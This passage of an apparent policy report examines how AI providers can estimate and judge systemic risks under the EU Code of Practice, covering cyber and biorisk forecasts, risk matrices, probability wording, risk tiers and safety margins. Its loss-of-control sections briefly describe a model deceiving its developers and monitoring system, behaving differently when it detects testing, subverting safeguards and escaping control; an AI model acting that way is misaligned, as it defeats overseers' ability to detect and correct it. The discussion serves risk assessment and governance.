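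For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional personas, so most of the published results depend on a language model's judgement of the danger from language models. One human expert looked through the answers for implausible values.

The human experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some also seemed to be poor judges of their own uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's should normally give a wider range, but the correlation between an expert's distance from the others and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without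 considering the baseline.

The team could compare people with the language model only on the ransomware scenario. For probabilities, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but for quantities they were up to 70% lower. These gaps grow when estimates are multiplied. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. In some cases, the human estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one. Other researchers have also had mixed results. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which focuses on how to evaluate panels of language models, cites an earlier study in which the models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

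AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The reduction was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Some of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from how the language model's estimates represent uncertainty.

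Nobody has checked these results against actual losses. Murray and colleagues call them illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but a Signatory needs its estimate to make a decision. It could adopt the structure of these risk models, but it would need better inputs.

The results also depend on the assumption that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, with no working safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets this full access. For the comparison in its Model Report, a provider could leave this factor out for the fully elicited model and include it for the model with mitigations.

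### Forecasts of biological attacks

Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, so estimates of them depend more heavily on judgement. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the chance that an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. His risk model has six parameters:

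- the number of people with relevant education;
- the share of them who could make the virus;
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic (about 20%);
- the number of deaths if it does (about 2.5 million).

Righetti asks what would happen if AI enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He concludes that, without further safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The number of people able to carry out an attack would increase about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability would increase only about sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people are not laboratory biologists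 with doctorates, and Righetti thinks people without that background are less likely to try.

Righetti's 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. The reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis and may have stayed close to his figures, so their agreement with him is less reassuring than agreement between independent estimates would be.

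Righetti also worked on a larger survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Participants estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports answers from 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in laboratory experiments.

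The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also took measures against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

Most of the expert participants underestimated how fast AI test scores would improve. They expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to tests by the Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

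Predictions about a later laboratory trial erred in the opposite direction. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some participants had only the internet, and the others also had language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results.

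| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results wasn't statistically significant, so the trial found no evidence that the language models helped. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the worst predictions, but the groups were too small to draw firm conclusions about who forecasts best.

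This is a rare case in which researchers have checked part of a numerical risk estimate against reality, which Jackson and colleagues call partial validation. The trial tested one step in the chain, whether a novice can do the laboratory work, using models that are now more than a year old. It can't confirm or refute any estimate of the probability of an epidemic.

The participants disagreed widely about that probability. Before the trial's results came out, the median estimate among the 77 participants was 0.3% for an outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The median fell to 0.2% and the range became much narrower. The range may have narrowed partly because people moved towards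 the group's view, and that kind of agreement wouldn't show that the group was right.

In the first survey, the median expert said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the time of the second survey, yet the median estimate there was 0.3%, the same as the original baseline. This suggests that providers should be wary of conditional forecasts, because experts may not raise their estimates when the condition comes true. However, the surveys had different participants and wording, so the difference doesn't prove that anybody was inconsistent.

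The second survey also asked how the results of future trials would change participants' estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without them, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. These participants therefore thought a fivefold improvement in laboratory success would roughly double the risk of an outbreak.

### Where the method is weakest

Scenario-based estimates leave out the risk from scenarios the provider didn't model. For example, a provider that models ransomware and phishing but not attacks on hospitals' suppliers will underestimate its total cyber risk. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, which is a serious defect when an estimate is meant to show that a model is safe.

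Probabilistic risk assessment for AI, a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, is an attempt to solve this problem. Assessors go systematically through the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its environment allows it to do and the areas of society it could affect, rather than starting from a few familiar attacks. They then trace pathways forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system. They report bands of risk instead of precise probabilities, and write down their assumptions. Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors. The method's value will depend on whether different assessors reach similar answers about the same model.

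#### Loss of control

The procedure is hard to apply to loss of control because it starts from a baseline. Analysts can count ransomware attacks from before criminals had useful AI, but there is no comparable record of people losing control of advanced models. If the baseline is zero, multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues face the same difficulty with attacks that don't yet happen, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant, and say these attacks require a different kind of risk modelling.

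Splitting the scenario into steps is also less helpful for loss of control. For cyberattacks, analysts can take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, but Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for loss of control. The steps may also be closely related, since a model that deceives its developers about its goals may also be able to deceive the monitoring system that should catch it. If the developers and the monitoring system each fail to catch the model 1% of the time, treating them as independent gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail, when the real chance could be close to 1 in 100. And if a model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may not show what it would do elsewhere.

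#### Harmful manipulation

Propaganda and fraud provide plenty of historical experience with manipulation, but it is hard to say what counts as one event. Unlike a ransomware attack, which has a victim and a date, a campaign to mislead voters might change millions of opinions slightly without changing the election result. An experiment can measure whether people change their answers after talking to a model. To estimate the probability of serious harm from that result, a provider would also need to know how many people the campaign would reach, how long the effect would last and what rival campaigns would do. Vanschoren describes evaluation in this area as in its early stages. A provider could more credibly quantify the risk of a narrow scenario, such as investment fraud with personalised messages, than the risk of distorted public debate.

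#### Adversaries who adapt

Attackers look for weaknesses and defenders change their behaviour in response, which engineers don't have to account for when they model a valve failing in a reactor. Murray and colleagues give the example of the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both steal and encrypt victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. A risk model that treats encryption as a necessary step would miss these attacks.

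Their own risk models cover attackers' use of AI in detail but not defenders' response to it, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. If organisations in the invented example improved their defences enough to bring the success rate back down to 5%, the AI model would add 0.5 successful attacks a year (30 × 5% − 1.0) instead of 1.4, and the added chance of a EUR 1 billion attack would be 0.5%. A provider could therefore make its model look much safer just by assuming that everyone else will defend themselves well.

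One alternative is a more elaborate Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that point to it. Jackson and colleagues describe a version that includes defences as well as attacks. But standard networks can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent two sides that keep reacting to each other. They also require many probabilities. An event that depends on three yes-or-no factors needs eight, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Keeping the risk model simple and updating it often may be more realistic, and it fits the Code's usual six-month cycle.

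### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

A figure such as 1.4% can look like a measurement even though it is calculated from guesses. In the invented example, the range of 0.8% to 2.6% reflects uncertainty about only one input, the success rate with the model. If the model also made successful attacks more damaging, so that 2% rather than 1% of them caused EUR 1 billion in damage, the added risk would be 3.8% (2.4 × 2% − 1.0 × 1%), well outside the range. A reader who took the range to cover everything that might be wrong would be misled. More detail wouldn't necessarily help, because each additional step needs another guess.

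A provider that writes "low" instead of 1.4% is still guessing how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do, but it doesn't show those guesses. Numbers let others find the assumption they disagree with, which is the main reason Murray and colleagues give for publishing theirs. Numbers also make it possible to prove an estimate wrong. If the forecasters in the Active Site study had said that language models would "help somewhat", it would have been hard to say how wrong they were. They said 27% and the answer was 5.2%, so the error was clear, and 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk.

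Providers can avoid much of the false precision by reporting a range and stating their assumptions. "Roughly 1% to 3% a year, assuming that attacks don't become more damaging" is a better summary of the example than "1.4%". They should also say which inputs come from data and which from opinion, and show how the result changes when they vary each input.

Comparing safeguards can require less accuracy than estimating the expected damage. Jackson and colleagues observe that two risk models can give different estimates of the damage and still identify the same safeguards as most effective. In the invented example, a safeguard that kept the success rate at 5% would leave 0.5 additional successes a year, and one that kept the number of attempts at 20 would leave 0.6 (20 × 8% − 1.0). The first is slightly better, and this doesn't depend on the doubtful 1%, because that figure affects both equally.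 But it does depend on the success rate with the model. If that were 6% instead of 8%, the second safeguard would leave only 0.2 and would be clearly better. The provider would therefore need better evidence on the success rate before choosing.

The objection is much stronger when an estimate is compared with a fixed limit. Estimates that range from 0.005% to 1% would fall on both sides of almost any limit a regulator might choose. Averaging several models, as weather forecasters do, only partly solves this problem. Forecasters find out every day what the weather was, so they can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. A provider with a commercial interest in releasing its model could also choose whichever defensible assumptions put its estimate below the limit.

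## Making an estimate in words or with a matrix

A provider that distrusts its own figures, or has none, can give the AI Office an estimate in words, as the Code permits. This avoids the false precision of a figure such as 1.4%. But people interpret the same word differently, and a matrix that combines worded ratings of probability and severity can rank a small risk above a much larger one.

### How to make a worded estimate

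The simplest estimate is a qualitative score. A group of assessors reads the evidence on a risk and chooses a level from a short list, such as "low", "moderate", "high" and "critical". Each level needs a description that somebody outside the group could apply. For example, "high" could be described as "the model enables attacks that close hospitals in more than one member state", whereas "serious concern" would be too vague.

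To use a matrix, assessors choose a level of probability and a level of impact separately, then look up the overall rating in the cell where the two meet. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that assessors must rate the cells before they place any risks in the matrix. Otherwise, they could change a cell's rating after seeing which risk falls in it.

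This small invented matrix has a semi-quantitative scale on both sides, with a range of numbers behind each word:

| | Very unlikely (below 1% a year) | Unlikely (1% to below 10%) | Likely (10% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact (EUR 1 billion or more) | Moderate | High | Critical |
| Medium impact (EUR 100 million to below EUR 1 billion) | Low | Moderate | High |

In the running example, the model adds a chance of about 1.4% a year that a cyberattack on organisations in the EU causes EUR 1 billion or more in damage. That probability counts as "unlikely" and that damage as "high impact", so the overall rating is "high".

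Whichever form a provider chooses, its readers need five things:

- Defined levels. The definitions can be numerical even if the label is a word. For example, METR defines "mass casualties" in its example Framework as more than 100 deaths.
- A time period, since the Code doesn't set one.
- A unit of harm, such as euros, deaths or people affected. A provider that uses several units needs a separate set of impact levels for each.
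- A statement of confidence. This concerns the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the harm. One provider may call an attack "unlikely" after two years of research, and another because it has found little evidence either way.
- Reasons. Readers should be able to see why the assessors chose this level and not the one above it.

### What a matrix loses

The cell for "unlikely" and "high impact" covers probabilities from 1% to just under 10% a year. The provider's 1.4% therefore gets the same rating as a risk of 9%, which is more than six times as large. Yet the low end of the provider's range, 0.8%, falls into the next cell and gets only "moderate", so the rating can change even when experts disagree by less than a factor of two.

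This also distorts the incentive to improve safety. A safeguard that reduces a risk from 9% to 1.1% leaves the rating unchanged, while one that reduces it from 1.1% to 0.9% improves it.

A matrix can even put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one kind of attack has a 9% chance per year of causing EUR 0.9 billion in damage, an expected loss of EUR 81 million. Another has a 1.1% chance of causing EUR 1.1 billion, an expected loss of about EUR 12 million. Both count as "unlikely", but the first is rated "moderate" because it falls in the lower impact row, while the second is rated "high". A provider that followed the matrix would address the second risk first, even though its expected loss is about a seventh of the first's.

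In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Cox also showed that matrices can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard puts two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

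The errors are worst if severe harms tend to be rarer than mild ones. A matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random, which Cox calls "worse than useless". Vatanpour and colleagues describe his example, which uses a matrix with only two levels on each side and risks whose frequency and severity always add up to the same total.

Suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, that "high" starts at 0.5, and that the two always add up to 0.75. A risk with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is rated "medium" because its frequency is high, although the product of the two is only 0.065. A risk with 0.375 for both is rated "low", although its product is 0.14. Every "medium" risk in this example has a smaller product than every "low" one. Real risks don't follow such an exact rule, but AI risks probably show the same general pattern, with frequent small frauds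 and rare disasters.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They took 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, estimated how common each was from Canadian data for 1987 to 1996, and gave each a severity score between 10 and 100,000. The more severe infections tended to be much rarer (a correlation of −0.81). The matrix's "low" category contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a 1,000-fold range, but the matrix never placed a real infection in a higher category than one with a larger calculated risk. The researchers found such reversals only after they added four invented data points that fitted the trend. The test was limited, since no real infection had a frequency between about 0.003% and 1%. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to "inform, but not drive" decisions.

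### When expected loss is the wrong yardstick

These criticisms depend on the assumption that risks should be ranked by multiplying probability by severity. The Act is also compatible with the view that rare disasters deserve extra weight.

That view can't justify the reversal in the cyberattack example, because the two attacks cause almost the same damage. Suppose a provider thinks the badness of an attack grows as some power of the damage. To rank the 1.1% risk of EUR 1.1 billion above the 9% risk of EUR 0.9 billion, it would need a power of more than 10. Doubling the damage would then make an attack over 1,000 times as bad, which few people would accept.

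The view is much more plausible when severities are far apart. In the transfusion data, about one blood donor in a million had HIV, which had a severity score of 100,000, so the calculated risk was 0.1. About 30% had TT virus, which the researchers put in the mildest category with a score of 10, so the risk was 3, thirty times that of HIV. Somebody might still rank HIV higher, without making a mathematical mistake, because they think it is much more than 10,000 times as bad as TT virus or that rare but terrible harms deserve extra weight. A provider can design its matrix to reflect such a view, as long as it does so deliberately and explains the weighting.

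Numbering the levels often gives some risks more weight than intended. Suppose an organisation numbers its levels of probability and damage from 1 to 5, with each level ten times the one below, and multiplies the two numbers. A risk at level 1 for probability and level 5 for damage scores 5, while a risk at level 3 for both scores 9. But the two have the same expected loss, because the first has 100 times the damage and a hundredth of the probability. With tenfold steps, the organisation should add the level numbers instead, which gives 6 in both cases. Multiplying them makes rare disasters look less important than moderate risks, whereas a cautious provider would want to give rare disasters more weight.

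Ratings are also hard to combine. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard that lists this as a limitation of matrices, since nobody can say how many low risks make a medium one. If a provider splits its cyber risk into ten independent scenarios, each with a 5% chance per year, all ten are "unlikely" in the matrix above. But the chance that at least one happens in a year is 40% (1 − 0.95^10), which is "likely". A provider could therefore make a risk look smaller by dividing it into more scenarios.

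### How people read words for probability

The best-known scale of probability words comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research for governments. The scale has seven terms, each with a numerical meaning, from "virtually certain" (over 99%) to "exceptionally unlikely" (under 1%). Psychologists have studied how well the scale works.

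*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment in which 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some of them slightly altered. For each sentence, they gave the probability they thought it was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range next to the probability term in every sentence, with one group seeing the IPCC's own ranges and the other seeing narrower ones.

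| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading without numbers in the text | Median reading with numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, the median reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. The table of definitions didn't help much. Of the people who could open it, only 7.5% gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely below 10%, while 52% gave one entirely above 10%. Putting numbers in the text worked better, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the IPCC's ranges, down from 53%.

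The wording of some sentences may explain the results. The researchers rewrote four sentences to balance the terms. In one, it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", which is hard to follow. However, they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

Budescu later led a similar study in 24 countries. According to Fordham University, where he works, the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Putting numbers next to the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that even then, only 40% of answers matched the IPCC's definitions. Budescu told them that some participants' beliefs about the climate may have affected their answers.

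AI Office staff are specialists and can ask a provider what it meant, so they would probably do better than these volunteers. But they also have opinions about AI, which could affect how they read "unlikely". The experiments suggest that a provider should give the range each time it uses the term, rather than rely on a table of definitions in an annex.

Providers also shouldn't adopt the IPCC's scale unchanged, because its lowest term covers everything below 1%, where many estimates of AI catastrophes fall. Righetti estimated that, without the assumed AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic from a small group's engineered virus was 0.15%. On the IPCC's scale, both this and a one-in-a-million chance would be "exceptionally unlikely". The invented matrix above has the same problem, because its lowest column has no lower limit. A scale for AI catastrophes needs several levels below 1%, perhaps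 in tenfold steps.

### The case for words

People who prefer words have three good arguments.

One reason to use words is that some uncertainties are too deep to quantify. According to Budescu and colleagues, the IPCC chose words because some of the events it describes are ambiguous and the sources of uncertainty are hard to specify and measure. Words also let authors who disagree endorse the same sentence. For AI, the clearest example is loss of control, which has no baseline and no agreed list of steps leading to it, so a figure such as 0.4% would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

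Deep uncertainty is a good reason to avoid precise figures, but a provider can still express a vague estimate in numbers by giving a wide range, such as 0.01% to 5%. If the evidence is too weak to support any range, it's also too weak to support a reassuring word such as "unlikely". The provider should then say that it can't put an upper limit on the probability, and explain why.

The argument about harms that have no natural unit is stronger. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, contrasts the tangible, quantifiable threats to life from AI in medical equipment or critical infrastructure with threats to democracy and fundamental rights, which he calls "more abstract, diffuse and difficult to quantify". He also notes that systemic risks are ambiguous, meaning that experts can interpret the same scientific results differently. For example, two people may agree on how many voters saw a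 false video and still disagree about how badly it damaged the election.

Converting that damage into euros would make it look comparable to a cyberattack without showing how bad it was. A matrix can do the same thing less visibly. If its "high impact" row covers both EUR 1 billion in damage and a disrupted election, the provider has in effect decided that they are equally bad. It's better to describe the severity of such harms directly, for example by how many people they affect, how long they last and whether anyone can repair them. METR includes "remediability", or how far a harm can be undone, among the characteristics a developer should consider when selecting risks for analysis.

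A provider can estimate probability even when severity has no unit. It could define an event that observers could recognise, such as a covert campaign that uses the model, reaches at least a million voters in one member state and comes to light only after the vote. It could then give a range for the chance of that event in a year and explain in words why the event would matter. This wouldn't cover every way a model might damage democracy, but it would be more informative than only rating the impact as "high".

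The remaining argument for using words is that people then have to give reasons. A provider that reports only "1.4%" hides how much the figure depends on the doubtful 1% share of very damaging attacks. In a page of argument, the provider could explain where that share came from, why the experts disagreed and what would change their minds. The AI Office could then challenge a particular step in the reasoning.

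But this is an argument for giving reasons, which providers can do with either kind of estimate. Words also let a provider decide, case by case, what "moderate" means. That gives it more control over the result, which is a drawback when it wants to sell the model. Carey argues that the Act already leaves key decisions about what counts as systemic risk to private companies.

### Which worded estimates hold up

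A single score without definitions fails almost completely, and is useful only as a headline above separate estimates of probability and severity.

A matrix with undefined words is a little better because it shows whether the provider is worried about the probability or the impact. But assessors who agree completely about a risk may still choose different cells. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes this problem in weather forecasting, where two forecasters with identical views of a storm could issue different warnings.

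Taggart and Wilke, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, designed a matrix that avoids several of these faults. They define every level in numbers, and each severity level above the lowest means "this much or more". In their example of heavy rain in Sydney, those levels are more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres in 24 hours. The forecaster chooses a probability category for each one, and the most serious resulting warning applies.

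They show that if severity levels are separate bands instead, a forecast can produce a warning when a clearly more threatening one does not. Suppose a warning requires at least a 10% chance in some band. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain produces no warning, even though it gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse does produce a warning.

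AI providers could copy this design. The running example has one level of this kind, EUR 1 billion or more. If a tenth of those attacks would cause damage of EUR 10 billion or more, the model would add about a 0.14% chance per year of an attack that large. The provider would then report the chance for both levels.

The design can still rank risks in the wrong order near a boundary. The 9% risk of EUR 0.9 billion would get a lower rating than the 1.1% risk of EUR 1.1 billion, since only the second reaches the EUR 1 billion level. Readers can see the problem only if the provider prints the figures next to the ratings.

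Research on probability words also supports this. Budescu and colleagues recommend using words and numbers together and making the range as wide or narrow as the evidence justifies. Budescu (2016) repeated this advice to the IPCC. For example, if "likely" normally means 60% to 85%, authors should be free to write "likely (65%-75%)" when the data are good enough. In the 2009 experiment, readers gave narrower ranges themselves when they were shown narrower ones.

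For the running example, a provider could write: "Our model is unlikely (about 1.4% a year, range 0.8% to 2.6%) to lead to an additional cyberattack that causes EUR 1 billion or more in damage to organisations in the EU. Our confidence in this estimate is low. The range covers only our uncertainty about how often attacks succeed. We estimated the share of attacks that cause this much damage by extrapolating from smaller losses, and if that share were twice as high, the risk would also be twice as high."

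This fits in a short paragraph and includes all five things readers need. The provider can also partly check it against events. An attack that causes EUR 1 billion in damage is too rare to show within a few years whether 1.4% was right. But the provider also predicted about 2.4 successful attacks a year with the model, and it could compare that figure with incident records after a year or two. Taggart and Wilke developed scoring rules for this purpose, which reward forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. Providers could apply similar rules to the more common harms, which would give them some evidence of how far to trust their assessors on the rare ones.

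## Deciding whether the estimated risk is acceptable

Once a provider has estimated a risk, it has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code calls this step the acceptance determination, and Commitment 4 allows a Signatory to go ahead with its model only if the outcome is positive. The Code describes in some detail how a Signatory should reach the decision, but it doesn't define "acceptable". In the running example, the provider estimates that its model adds a 1.4% chance per year of a cyberattack that causes EUR 1 billion or more in damage, and the Code doesn't specify whether that is too much.

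### Defining risk tiers

Measure 4.1 requires a Signatory to define risk tiers, the levels of risk that it will use to judge acceptability. It needs tiers for each systemic risk on its list, and they must meet three conditions:

- Their definitions must refer to the model's capabilities. They may also refer to its propensities (what it tends to do), to risk estimates or to other suitable metrics.
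- They must be measurable.
- At least one of them must be a tier that the model hasn't reached.

The provider in the running example could define its tiers by the hardest hacking tasks that its model solves half the time. These tiers are invented:

| Tier | Time a human expert needs for such a task | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | Filter requests for help with attacks |
| 2 | 8 hours | Give access only to vetted users |
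| 3 | 40 hours | Keep the model off the market |

A model that can solve three-hour tasks is in tier 1, with two tiers above it. The last column reflects Measure 1.1, which requires the Framework to describe, at a high level, the mitigations that would be needed at each tier. A Signatory should therefore know which mitigations the next tier would need before any of its models reaches that tier.

If the model reached tier 3, however, the provider could add a fourth tier at 200 hours and relax the requirements for tier 3. It would have to explain the change in a changelog, justify the new criteria and give the AI Office the new Framework within five business days of confirming it. But it would again meet the condition that the scale include a tier the model has not reached.

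The deadlines also allow a new Signatory to set its tiers late. It must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. By then it may know how the model performed in tests, and could set the tiers just above those results. Vatanpour and his co-authors had the same concern about the cells of a risk matrix.

The rule on tiers has one exception. A Signatory may use other appropriate criteria for a risk if tiers aren't suitable and it isn't one of the four specified risks. For damage to democratic processes, for example, a provider might find no capability worth measuring and rely on a limit on probability alone. It couldn't do this for cyberattacks, because they are a specified risk and so need tiers, which must be defined with reference to capabilities. This is a little odd, since cyberattacks are probably the specified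 risk with the most data to support numerical estimates.

### The gap between the estimate and the decision

Commitment 4's most important gap is that a Signatory never has to compare its risk estimate with a limit. Tiers must refer to capabilities and only "may" incorporate risk estimates. The acceptance determination must "take into account" the information from identifying and analysing the risks, which includes the estimate. But a provider could note its 1.4% estimate, see that the model is in tier 1 and approve the release, and it might have made the same decision if the estimate had been 0.1% or 10%.

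Risk can also change when capabilities don't. Suppose the model becomes popular with criminals, who make 60 serious attempts a year instead of 30. At the same success rate, the model would then add 3.8 successful attacks a year (60 × 8% − 1.0) instead of 1.4, and the added chance of a EUR 1 billion attack would rise from 1.4% to about 3.8%. The model would still solve the same hacking tasks, so it would stay in tier 1.

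There are good reasons to define tiers by capabilities. A provider can measure a capability before release, and others can repeat the test. An estimate of risk depends on guesses about how many people will attack and how well their targets will defend themselves, so it is hardly "measurable" in the way a test score is. A provider could also adjust those guesses until the model fell into an acceptable tier.

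But these are reasons to use capabilities as an early warning, not to disregard the estimate in the final decision. If a model seems safe based on its tier but unsafe based on the estimate, taking the estimate into account probably requires the Signatory to at least explain the conflict. This gives the estimate some weight, but the Signatory still decides how much.

A provider can close the gap, for example by stating that tier 2 applies once the model solves eight-hour tasks or once the added risk exceeds 1% a year, whichever comes first. The model in the example would then already be in tier 2, and only vetted users would get access. The Code permits this because the definition still refers to capabilities.

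### Adding a safety margin

When a Signatory applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin, an allowance for error and change. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- The sources of the risk. For example, the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment.
- The assessment. The evaluations may not have brought out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
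- The mitigations. People may get round the safeguards or switch them off, and the model itself may subvert them.

Measure 4.1 doesn't specify how large the margin should be. If a tier is based on capabilities, a provider could act before the model reaches it, for instance by restricting access when the model can solve six-hour tasks instead of eight-hour ones. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the model improves. If further training and better tools doubled the length of the tasks it can solve every six months, it would go from six hours to eight in about two and a half months, well before the next regular update of its Model Report. For the margin to last six months, the provider would have to act at four hours.

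If the limit is a number, the margin can be a multiplier. The Code sets no numerical limit, although regulators in some other industries do. The table shows the result in the running example if the provider adopted a limit of 1% or 5% a year for the risk its model adds.

| Figure compared with the limit | Limit of 1% a year | Limit of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range, 0.8% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
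| Best estimate, 1.4% | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
| High end of the range, 2.6% | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
| High end with a margin of two, 5.2% | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

Under the 1% limit, the provider could not release the model based on its best estimate, but it could if it relied on the most optimistic experts. A limit therefore does little good unless the provider also states, before it sees the results, which part of the range of estimates it will compare with the limit.

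The high end of the estimate is 2.6%, which is within the 5% limit. A safety margin that doubles it gives 5.2%, which changes the risk from acceptable to unacceptable. The provider's own doubts are enough to justify doubling. If 2% rather than 1% of successful attacks caused EUR 1 billion in damage, both with and without the model, the high end would be 5.2%. Covering that uncertainty alone would take the whole margin, leaving none for improvements in the model or failures of its safeguards.

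The high end of the range reflects only doubts about the success rate with the model. Doubling it adds a margin for other errors, so it doesn't count the same uncertainty twice. A provider that doubled the best estimate instead would get 2.8% and could release the model. If a provider's range covered all its inputs, it could reasonably use a smaller multiplier.

The Code refers to the accuracy of past assessments, but this is hard to apply because there are few past assessments to check. The experts' forecasts about AI and virology suggest that the next estimate could be far off, but they erred in both directions, so they don't show whether it will be too high or too low. A safety margin matters most when the estimate is too low.

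### Judging the overall risk

A Signatory has to determine whether each systemic risk, and "the overall systemic risk", is acceptable. The second judgement could change the outcome, because many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose a provider has six risks, each with a 0.9% chance per year of causing a disaster, and a limit of 1% for each. Each risk is acceptable on its own, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 5.3% (1 − 0.991^6).

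The Code provides no method for this addition, and one would be hard to find. The calculation above works only if all six disasters are comparable. A provider that measures cyberattacks in euros, epidemics in deaths and manipulation in voters reached has no common unit, so it has to decide how the harms compare. It could choose a severity level for each risk, such that it considers all the levels equally bad, and then combine the probabilities of reaching them. But someone would have to defend the claim that a EUR 1 billion cyberattack is as bad as a given number of deaths.

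The risks also overlap and have common causes. A model that escapes its developers' control might do most of its damage through cyberattacks, so a provider could count the same event as both a loss of control and a cyberattack. One jailbreak could get a model to help with hacking, weapons and fraud at once. Common causes make it more likely that several disasters happen together, which may be much worse than the same number spread over many years.

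A provider could more simply treat the overall risk as acceptable if each separate risk is, but that would make the second judgement pointless, and Measure 4.1 refers to the overall risk several times. It would be better at least to lower the limit for each risk so that the total stays tolerable. For example, a provider that wanted to keep the total below 1% a year across six risks could allow each about 0.17%. This isn't possible with tiers defined only by capabilities, because a provider can't add a tier for hacking to a tier for persuasion. It would then have to rely on a reasoned judgement, but could at least explain which risks might occur together and which safeguards protect against several of them.

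### Proceeding, stopping and giving reasons

Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may proceed with developing, using or selling a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. An unacceptable result could therefore require a provider to stop training the model or stop using it internally.

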